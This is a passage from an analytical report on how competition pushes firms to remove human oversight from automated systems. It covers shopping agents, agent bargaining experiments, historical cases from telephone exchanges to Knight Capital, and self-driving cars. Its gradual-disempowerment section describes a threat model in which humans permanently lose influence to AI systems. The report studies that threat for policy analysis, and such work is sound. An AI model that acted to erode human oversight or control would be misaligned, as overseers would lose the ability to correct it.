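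An analyst who needs ten minutes to approve a response is fast enough for the average intruder but much too slow for the fastest. This is a good reason to let software disconnect a suspicious laptop by itself, since a false alarm would take up perhaps an hour of an employee's time, but not to let it shut down a factory. Attackers' speed forces a company to automate only the steps where seconds matter, and CrowdStrike, which sells automated defences, has an interest in making it seem that there are many such steps.

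### Shopping agents and Amazon

Online shop owners become counterparties to agents that shop for people, such as Meta's Muse. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed outside agents, while Amazon has tried to keep them out and eBay and Kohl's restrict them to varying degrees. If many people came to shop through agents, each shop that admitted agents would cause the shops that refused them to lose more sales.

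Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping features. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect, which The Daily Upside estimates at nearly $84 billion this year. Much of it comes from merchants who pay for higher placement in search results, which an agent may ignore.

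So far, refusing has probably cost Amazon little. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports Meta's claims that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by late October, that over a quarter had used it for shopping, and that the average purchase exceeded $200. If each of those shoppers made one purchase, they spent about $500 million in seven weeks. Amazon's North American business took in more than $1 billion a day in 2025, so it would have lost less than 1% of its sales there even if all those purchases would otherwise have gone to Amazon.

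Amazon responded with its own agent. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says more than 400 million customers used its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the past year, and that American customers who shop through it spend 50% more per order. This doesn't show that Alexa makes people spend more, since they may use it for larger purchases, but it explains why Amazon would rather supply the agent than let in somebody else's. Shopping agents can also spread without ending human approval, since Muse still waits for the user's approval before it buys anything.

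Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, tests whether a shop can use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the assistant from the site, finding that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had broken computer-hacking laws. Stays during the appeal kept the ban from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

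On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools. This was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may use websites for people, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Anti-hacking law punishes entering a computer without permission. The judges called the assistant a tool and held that its user had entered Amazon's computers.

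The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a more autonomous agent, or one that contacts the shop's servers directly, could still make its developer liable. Muse and the other personal agents launched in autumn 2026 run on computers in the cloud, so the ruling may not protect them.

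The court also weighed the public interest, holding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the judges left Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service, which Amazon cited when it blocked Muse. Amazon amended its complaint against Perplexity in September. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of it but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The dispute is unresolved, and for now the largest online shop in America is resisting outside agents.

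### Job applications, insurance claims and customer service

The pressure is easier to see where agents let one party create work for another with little effort. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using markets takes work, since people have to find prices, negotiate and check that the other side keeps its promises. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to do this work at very low cost, so that people compare more offers and attempt deals that were once not worth the trouble. But they warn that agents can also crowd a market. An applicant can use an agent to send a hundred applications with almost no effort, but each of the hundred employers then has to read one.

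Many employers report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years. Applicants have good reason to use automated help. In an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online platform, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that those who got such help with their résumés were hired 8% more often. The advantage shrinks as more applicants get the same help. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied proposals on Freelancer.com and found that employers used to pay extra for workers who tailored their proposals but stopped once language models could do the tailoring. They estimated that without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

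An applicant who writes her own letters now needs software to keep the chance she had, and the employer needs software to sort the applications. This fits the idea of one side's use of agents forcing the other to follow, but employers were screening applications automatically long before ChatGPT, so applicants' agents explain only part of employers' use of software. Automated screening isn't always worse for applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Those interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups.

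In American health insurance, insurers automated first. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but a doctor who approves a rejection in about a second isn't reviewing it. The health-research organisation KFF found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials.

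Free AI tools now write appeal letters, which could reduce how much insurers save by denying claims. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims of $500 each. If patients appeal 1% of them and win 44% of the appeals, the insurer pays $22,000. If they appeal half and win at the same rate, it pays $1.1 million. The extra appeals would probably be weaker, so the insurer would pay less than that, but it would also have 5,000 letters to answer instead of 100. It could respond by denying fewer claims or by buying software to reject the appeals too. Nobody has yet measured which response insurers choose.

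Customers' use of personal agents may next push companies to use agents in customer service. If personal agents tripled a shop's 1,000 monthly cases with easy questions, the extra 2,000 cases would cost the shop $6,000 a month if a $30-an-hour clerk spent about six minutes on each, or $1,000 if an agent handled them at 50 cents each. In November 2026 Zendesk announced a public directory where personal assistants can find a company's official support channel and companies can state when a request needs human review. In Zendesk's own survey, 63% of consumers thought companies would have to redesign customer service for personal assistants, and 84% wanted human help always to be available. The directory launched with seven named participants, so it is better evidence of what Zendesk expects than of companies pushing one another to adopt agents.

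### When agents bargain with each other

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers ordered meals or hired tradespeople from agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers only when the search showed them suitable businesses, and they did worse as the number of options grew. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did.

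A business whose clerk approved each offer would have lost most of its sales in that market, even with better food. This is the strongest experimental support for the claim that using agents on one side of a market pushes people out of the other. But the customers were simulated, the models date from 2025, and the reward for speed came from a flaw in the buyers' agents. A developer could remove much of that reward by instructing an agent to wait for five offers before choosing.

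In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then haggled with the other agents on a $100 budget. No one approved individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

Anthropic also ran versions in which it randomly gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each. They also sold items for two to three dollars more and bought them for two to three dollars less, which is more than a tenth of the price of most items. The extra deals presumably left both sides better off, but the better prices came at the other side's expense.

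The people with the weaker model didn't notice, and rated their deals as about equally fair. In the threshold model, a firm adopts because it can see what it is losing. Someone who doesn't know a better agent would have got her $3 more feels no pressure to buy one, at least until a vendor tells her. Hidden losses may slow a cascade, though they also let the stronger side keep its advantage longer.

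Agents can also lose the gains from a deal by bargaining too hard. People who bargain through a representative often want one who is less desperate to agree than they are. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human representative's, and warn of a "race to the bottom". Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a kettle and a buyer would pay $60, so a deal creates $20 of value. If each tells their agent to insist on $15 of it, there is no deal and the $20 is lost. In Anthropic's trial, instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference to the results, so the danger may be small for cheap household goods.

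Researchers disagree about whether richer parties will always have better agents. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry about an arms race that favours those with more computing power, data and skilled staff, as happened among high-speed stock traders. Shahidi and colleagues answer part of this worry by arguing that competition should make good agents cheap, because a developer can copy its best agent at almost no cost, whereas the best human negotiators are scarce. They make an exception for agents that perform better with more computing power, since people would then pay heavily for that power in expensive deals such as buying a house.

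### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from markets to whole societies. It claims that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they couldn't run without human work. If machines do the work better, companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that give it up. Firms stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which makes automation more necessary. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies can use their wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that seeks power, and the paper suggests that the loss of human influence could become permanent.

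One economic model gives an extreme version of the same outcome. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves faster than others, and buyers can't perfectly tell which. In the long run, all economic activity is AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Because this result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, it also supports inspecting them.

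Sceptics can object that competition doesn't affect every institution. Ten shops in the threshold model never adopt an agent, and each could survive if it can afford to lose $900 a month. No competitor can take a court's cases by ruling faster. But countries compete in trade and above all in war, so a government may face pressures that its courts do not.

People would also have their own AI systems, which could warn them about what they were losing and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it isn't enough for each system to do what its owner wants. This is convincing for firms but less so for voters. An agent that faithfully helps a shop owner keep up with her rivals may well advise her to remove the clerk, whereas voters could instruct their agents to look for policies that protect them all.

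The speed of the change also matters. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and the middle scenario by Korinek, Jones and their colleagues puts its share at 56.1% in 2030. People would probably see a much larger fall coming while they still had most of the income and all of the votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to weaken politics and culture before people act, but they describe how this could happen without measuring it, and such pressure has not yet swayed a company as strong as Amazon.

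### What stops a cascade

Blocking an agent works for a party that people will visit anyway. Amazon can block Muse because shoppers open Amazon's app on their own, but a small shop that did the same might disappear from the agent's suggestions.

A fee on agents discourages their use best if charged early. In the example of the 100 shops, a fee of $30 a month at the outset would have stopped even the first ten from adopting agents, because an agent would have cost them $110 a month and saved them $100. Once 90 shops have agents, the fee would have to reach about $410 a month to reverse the cascade. Shahidi and colleagues mention a real example, in which websites use the internet company Cloudflare to charge AI systems for reading their pages. Platforms could similarly charge people a little for each post or job application, which would make applying to a thousand jobs expensive without much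 burden on someone who applies to ten.

Verifying that a person was involved can restore the value of human effort. One system identifies people by scanning their irises. But someone can prove she is human, log in and then let an agent take over the account, so verification limits how many agents one person can run more than it limits what those agents do.

Law can remove the competitive pressure, because no company loses customers to rivals by following a rule that binds them all. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. If AI tools flood insurers there with appeals, the insurers can't let software reject them all, so denying fewer claims becomes cheaper, provided that the doctors spend more than a second or two on each case.

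## What happened when earlier systems lost their human operators?

Engineers have built machines that could run without their operators since the nineteenth century, so we can test the claim that competition removes people too early against a long record. Telephone exchanges, elevators, airline cockpits, stock markets and some chess tournaments all had people who operated or supervised a machine. We can compare these cases by what pressure there was to remove people, how long they stayed once the machine worked, why they stayed, and how safety and cost changed when they left.

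### Telephone exchanges

In the early telephone network, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

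The pressure came mainly from growth, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. A network with *Q* subscribers has this many possible connections:

$$\frac{Q(Q-1)}{2}$$

A city with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion possible pairs of callers. Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to the number of pairs. Compared with a town of 2,000 subscribers, the city then has 22.5 times as many customers but about 500 times the switching cost, so a machine that makes connections more cheaply saves 22.5 times as much per customer in the city. The formula probably exaggerates the difference, since calls rose only sixfold between 1902 and 1937 while telephones rose tenfold. But it helps explain why AT&T automated large cities first. The company was also short of qualified operators, and their wages were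 rising.

The 90 years between Strowger's invention and the last manual exchange overstate the delay in automating telephone switching. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no better service. Its engineers did not recommend the equipment for large cities until 1917, when they expected it to cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80%. Dial service covered 32% of the company's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but did not reach the smallest towns until the 1970s.

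Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the tickets used for billing, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. AT&T put letters on the dial because callers asked for exchanges by name. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges and teach people to dial. A shop that replaces the clerk who checks its refunds may similarly discover that she also noticed when a supplier's kettles kept arriving cracked.

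AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this period, so its history is weak evidence about the effects of competition. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that rivals would have slowed automation, because each company would have had fewer customers to spread the cost of the equipment across. They cite research on cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they had more competitors. This argument applies less to AI agents, since a shop can pay for an agent per case and leave the large fixed costs to the developer.

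Customers did not always share in the savings from dial service. Local newspapers reported that telephone rates rose in some places to cover the cost of installing it. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. The next generation of young women found other jobs, many of them clerical.

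### Elevators

Inventors were patenting push-button elevators by the late 1880s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Henn (2015), reporting for NPR, dates the automatic elevator to about 1900 and says the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. Elevator historian Lee Gray, quoted by Gizmodo, describes passengers who walked in, saw no operator and walked straight out.

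Passengers' fear may be only part of the reason elevators kept their operators. The engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first installation without operators to 1950, in a Dallas office building. If a busy building needed automatic doors before it could do without operators, the delay in removing them was about two years instead of 50. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that operators stayed both because they still performed essential tasks and because passengers felt safer with them.

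Strikes added to the pressure from wages to automate elevators. When New York's elevator operators went on strike in 1945, 1.5 million office workers couldn't get to their jobs and the city lost $100 million in taxes, according to Gizmodo. An owner comparing an operator's wages with the price of a machine might not have considered the risk of a strike until one happened.

Operators' unions argued that their members also provided security. In a 1953 press report in the Pessimists Archive, the president of a union of 4,000 operators and starters told tenants that operators prevented robberies and assaults, and that automatic elevators wouldn't lower their rent. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that an operator can do things that a comparison of machines leaves out.

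Elevator manufacturers added safety bumpers and automatic stopping before they removed the operator, because people could fall into the gap between the car and the floor faster than an operator could react. These devices would also have protected passengers in elevators with operators, so they are evidence that automation improved safety, but not that removing the operator did.

To calm passengers, elevator manufacturers added a red stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice that explained how to use them. Henn reported that Google's designers were studying these features for their self-driving car. The button let passengers intervene if something went wrong, and it worked because a stationary elevator is usually safe. A stop button gives much less protection on an aeroplane in flight, or when an agent has already sent a payment.

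### Airline cockpits

Many large airliners of the 1970s carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since 1965, and airlines wanted to save the third salary on larger ones too. Pilots' unions objected that a third person made flying safer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of jets safely, and the Boeing 767 entered service the next year with a crew of two. Removing the engineer caused no large and lasting rise in accidents. Airline safety continued to improve over the following decades, but so did engines, navigation and training, so the improvement isn't evidence that a smaller crew helped.

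Aircraft makers now want to reduce the crew again. *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, a planning document from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes technology that would let one pilot fly a large passenger plane during the cruise while the other rests. A more ambitious plan would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned research on both ideas, including surveys, workshops and simulator experiments. It concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the cruise proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. A lone pilot might fall ill, fall asleep or need to use the toilet. A resting colleague who has just woken needs time to become fully alert, and meanwhile nobody checks the first pilot's actions. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) dates the report to June 2025,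 four years after the project began.

The second pilot is hard to remove because airliner losses are rare but very expensive. If she costs $1,000 a flight and losing an airliner costs $1 billion, the break-even rule for reviewing an agent's actions says she is worth her salary if she prevents one loss in every million flights. An airline would need several million flights with one pilot to notice a difference that small, so a short trial couldn't settle the question. Gwern points out that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots are still a net gain. But accident figures leave out most of the errors that pilots catch.

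EASA therefore wants manufacturers to introduce the new technology in cockpits that still have two pilots and collect data there. Its rules bind every airline that operates in its territory, so no airline there can undercut the others by flying with one pilot first. This is the clearest example here of a regulator requiring proof of safety before human operators are removed, despite obvious commercial pressure.

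### Share trading and Knight Capital

In share trading, waiting for a person to act can lose the whole profit. For example, one futures contract and one investment fund track the same index of 500 large American companies, so their prices should move together. When the contract rises, the fund can lag by a few thousandths of a second. A program that sells the contract and buys the fund before it catches up makes a nearly certain profit, and only the fastest program gets it.

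According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit available from each stayed the same. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so they were already too slow for this kind of trade by 2005. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, found that traders on the London market raced for such opportunities about once a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

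Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame the race for speed on the design of the market. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so being slightly faster is worth a great deal even when everybody has the same information. Traders who offer prices to the public risk being too slow to update them, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors. They propose that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction every tenth of a second. Traders would then compete on price, because arriving a millisecond earlier would seldom matter.

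The proposal would end the waste but wouldn't bring people back, since a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to decide anything. A rule that makes speed less valuable would restore human supervision only if the exchange waited long enough for someone to read the order and think about it.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, began using new software to send orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what went wrong. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. That server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight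 lost over $460 million.

Staff had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had to watch the main risk monitor themselves because it raised no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked the limit to the software that sent the orders. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those too.

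Knight's human operators were only nominally on the loop. Slower precautions would have prevented the loss, which Gwern treats as a natural result of trading too fast for people to intervene. According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation could have found the server it had missed. A rule in force since 2011 also required brokers to have automatic limits that stop bad orders before they reach the market. Such a limit might slow each order slightly, which matters to a firm competing over microseconds, but checking an installation the week before does not slow trading.

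Competition explains why no person approved Knight's trades, but not why nobody checked the software. Knight bore most of the cost itself, so its carelessness can't be explained by losses falling on others either. Firms can underestimate a rare failure even when they will have to pay for it. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and it fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls.

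### Chess

People kept helping computers play chess for about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In "freestyle" tournaments, a person could use any software during a game. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person mostly decided which program to trust when the programs recommended different moves, rather than adding chess judgement.

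It isn't clear exactly when human help stopped improving a chess computer's play. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared teams of people using computers, from eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, with computers that played alone in those years. He judged both groups with a stronger program released in 2013. The groups were about equal in size, but the teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's choice of move. They had slightly fewer than half of the best performances when he ranked them by average size of error. The comparison is imperfect because many of the computers playing alone had more time per game. Gwern places the turning point around 2007, when people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

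For years after that, programs were so strong that choosing between them hardly mattered. Then new programs with very different approaches made the choice useful again, but by 2024 a program was making that choice. This is relevant to the idea that people will stay useful by managing several agents and picking the best result, because picking was the last job chess players lost.

Chess players could learn whether a person helped the software because every game ends with a clear result and a mistake loses only the game. A shop rarely gets such quick and reliable feedback about its refunds. In chess, competition removed people only from events that allowed software. Most tournaments ban computers, so people still play one another professionally.

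### Military drones: an unfinished case

A pilot usually controls a small drone by radio, so an enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. Software that can recognise the target and finish the attack without the signal makes jamming ineffective, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack. There is also pressure to automate defence against missiles or large groups of drones, because a person may not have time to approve every shot. Gwern writes that the US Air Force has also struggled to hire enough drone pilots.

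Armies can sometimes resist jamming without giving up human control. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly, but its use shows that pressure from jamming doesn't always lead to autonomy.

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. The Defense Department's directive on these weapons, updated in 2023, requires only that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a binding treaty against weapons that kill without human control, but the United States and Russia have resisted one. Countries can't rely on domestic law to restrain their enemies the way a careful airline can rely on it to restrain its rivals.

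In 2026 the department and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may set limits too. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that, during negotiations for a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using Claude in autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans, and the department rejected any limits imposed by a contractor. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from certain military contracts. The label is meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage.

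Anthropic argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government replied that the restrictions left the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable its systems during an operation. Both concerns are reasonable, because a weapon is dangerous if it fires at the wrong people or if a supplier's policy stops it from working in battle.

The courts have reached different conclusions. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. The majority held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to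 the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though other federal agencies can still buy it.

The dispute shows how a powerful customer can threaten a cautious supplier with large losses. It doesn't establish that the department planned to let Claude fire weapons without approval, since the department's stated objection was to a supplier's veto. Lin observed that the department could have just stopped using Claude, which is the ordinary pressure a supplier faces when a buyer prefers a less restrictive product. Hegseth's designation went further, and Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars. But the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, so a supplier whose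 product is hard to replace may have some power to hold out.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Pressure to remove people | Time after the technology worked | What kept people | Safety and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchanges | Growth, wages, shortage of operators | 2 years to the first dial exchange, about 60 to the last | Operators' other duties; small savings in small towns | Fewer operators; rates rose in some places |
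| Elevators | Wages, strikes | About 50 years from the first automatic elevators, 2 from automatic doors | Passengers' fear, essential tasks | Safety devices arrived before operators left |
| Cockpits, three to two | Salaries | About 17 years after smaller jets did it | Unions, regulators | One salary saved; no lasting rise in accidents |
| Cockpits, two to one | Salaries | Not yet removed | Regulators, fatigue, illness | Equal safety not demonstrated |
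| Share trading | Speed | Almost none | Very little | Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes |
| Freestyle chess | Winning | About 10 years after Deep Blue | Skill at choosing between programs | Stronger play; no safety at stake |
| Military drones | Jamming, speed, shortage of pilots | Unfinished | Policy, law, some suppliers | Unknown |

Share trading is the only case in which competition clearly removed people before the safeguards were ready, and even there a fast firm could have afforded most of the missing safeguards. Telephone and elevator operators were replaced slowly, largely because the early machines did only part of their job. Permission prompts are more like share trading, because Anthropic could remove them from Claude Code by changing a default. Replacing a clerk's whole job is more like replacing a telephone operator's.

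None of the cases proves that removing a person improved safety. Chess comes closest, since the person eventually made the results worse, but nobody's life depended on the results. In elevators and cockpits, engineers improved the machines while reducing the number of people running them, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes.

These cases are also a biased sample. Writers on automation tend to pick jobs that machines took over, or famous failures such as Knight's, and overlook abandoned attempts. If AT&T's engineers had given up after their disappointing tests in the early 1900s, few people would now cite those tests as evidence that operators were hard to replace.

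Studying only the jobs that lost their human operators makes automation look more certain and safer than it is. Suppose engineers try to automate 100 jobs. Twenty lose their operators after 20 years, another 20 after 60 years, and the other 60 never do. The completed cases alone would suggest that automation always succeeds and takes 40 years on average, although most of the jobs still have operators. They also leave out firms that removed their operators, had accidents and brought them back. The completed cases are useful for learning what keeps operators in place, such as duties that nobody wrote down or a regulator that demands proof, but they can't show how often those things are enough to keep them there.

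## What do self-driving cars show about forecasts of rapid autonomy?

Self-driving cars allow a fairer test, because companies announced dates for them before anyone knew whether the cars would succeed. In the 2010s, executives at Google, Tesla, Uber, Lyft and several carmakers expected driverless taxis within a few years.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | By 2017 some Phoenix families were riding in Google's cars, with a safety driver at the wheel |
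| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels or pedals will work in a ride service in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
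| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis will run in large cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Uber, 2017: it will buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos between 2019 and 2021 | Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Musk, 2019: Tesla will have a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's service began in 2025 |

Executives had reasons to name early dates because they were raising money and recruiting engineers, so their forecasts reflect what companies wanted investors to believe as well as what they expected. Musk has kept making such forecasts. In 2025 he said Tesla's service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). By September 2026 it covered parts of Texas and Florida.

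### Why the driver had to go

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told a conference in 2014 that rides could be expensive because customers were also paying for "the other dude in the car". Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour and covers 15 paid miles in that time, or $1.67 a mile. A self-driving car with a safety driver has the same wage cost, plus the price of its sensors, so the company saves money only once it can remove the safety driver.

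Tesla charges car owners $99 a month, or about $1,200 a year, for a supervised system that steers and brakes while they watch the road. In 2019 Musk claimed that a car able to work as a robotaxi would earn its owner $30,000 a year. If he was right, software that needed no supervision would be worth 25 times as much. Investors had priced in something close to the larger figure, so steady improvements to the supervised system could not satisfy them.

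Supervision also worked badly. When Google let employees try a supervised system on highways around 2013, cameras recorded them putting on make-up and, in one case, falling asleep. Google dropped the product and decided to build a car that needed no driver. A person who only watches costs as much as a driver but is less attentive, much like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

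### Why it took so long

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car without a steering wheel. Google's driverless service there began nine years later. In 2015 the car could already handle an ordinary trip, but nobody knew how it would handle unusual ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event on the road, such as a mattress falling from a truck, and each happens once in 10 million miles on average. A car would then meet a strange event about every 10,000 miles. In the 1.3 million miles Google had driven by the end of 2015, its cars would have met only about 120 of the 1,000 kinds. After 10 million miles, about 370 kinds would still be unseen, and after 30 million, about 50. Real roads are harder because some kinds of event are far rarer than others, and the rarest take the longest to encounter.

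Proving that the car is safe takes even longer than making it safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than people. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%:

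$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for those.

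The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. Developers update it constantly, so the miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Companies also had to expand one city at a time. Waymo, as Google's project became known, maps streets in detail before driving them, and it needs to learn local traffic, weather and rules. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Expansion has since sped up, with ten more cities added in the next two years.

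### Uber, Argo and Cruise

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Uber said the other crew member had mainly recorded data, but a second person might have noticed that the driver had stopped watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the driver's inattention and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber was far behind Waymo at the time, so the decision to cut the crew fits the claim that competition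 weakens supervision, though saving money could also explain it.

Argo AI closed because Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it in October 2022, not because of a disaster. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, and the company moved its money to supervised systems that it could sell sooner. Competition for investment drove both this decision and Ford's move towards autonomy in 2016.

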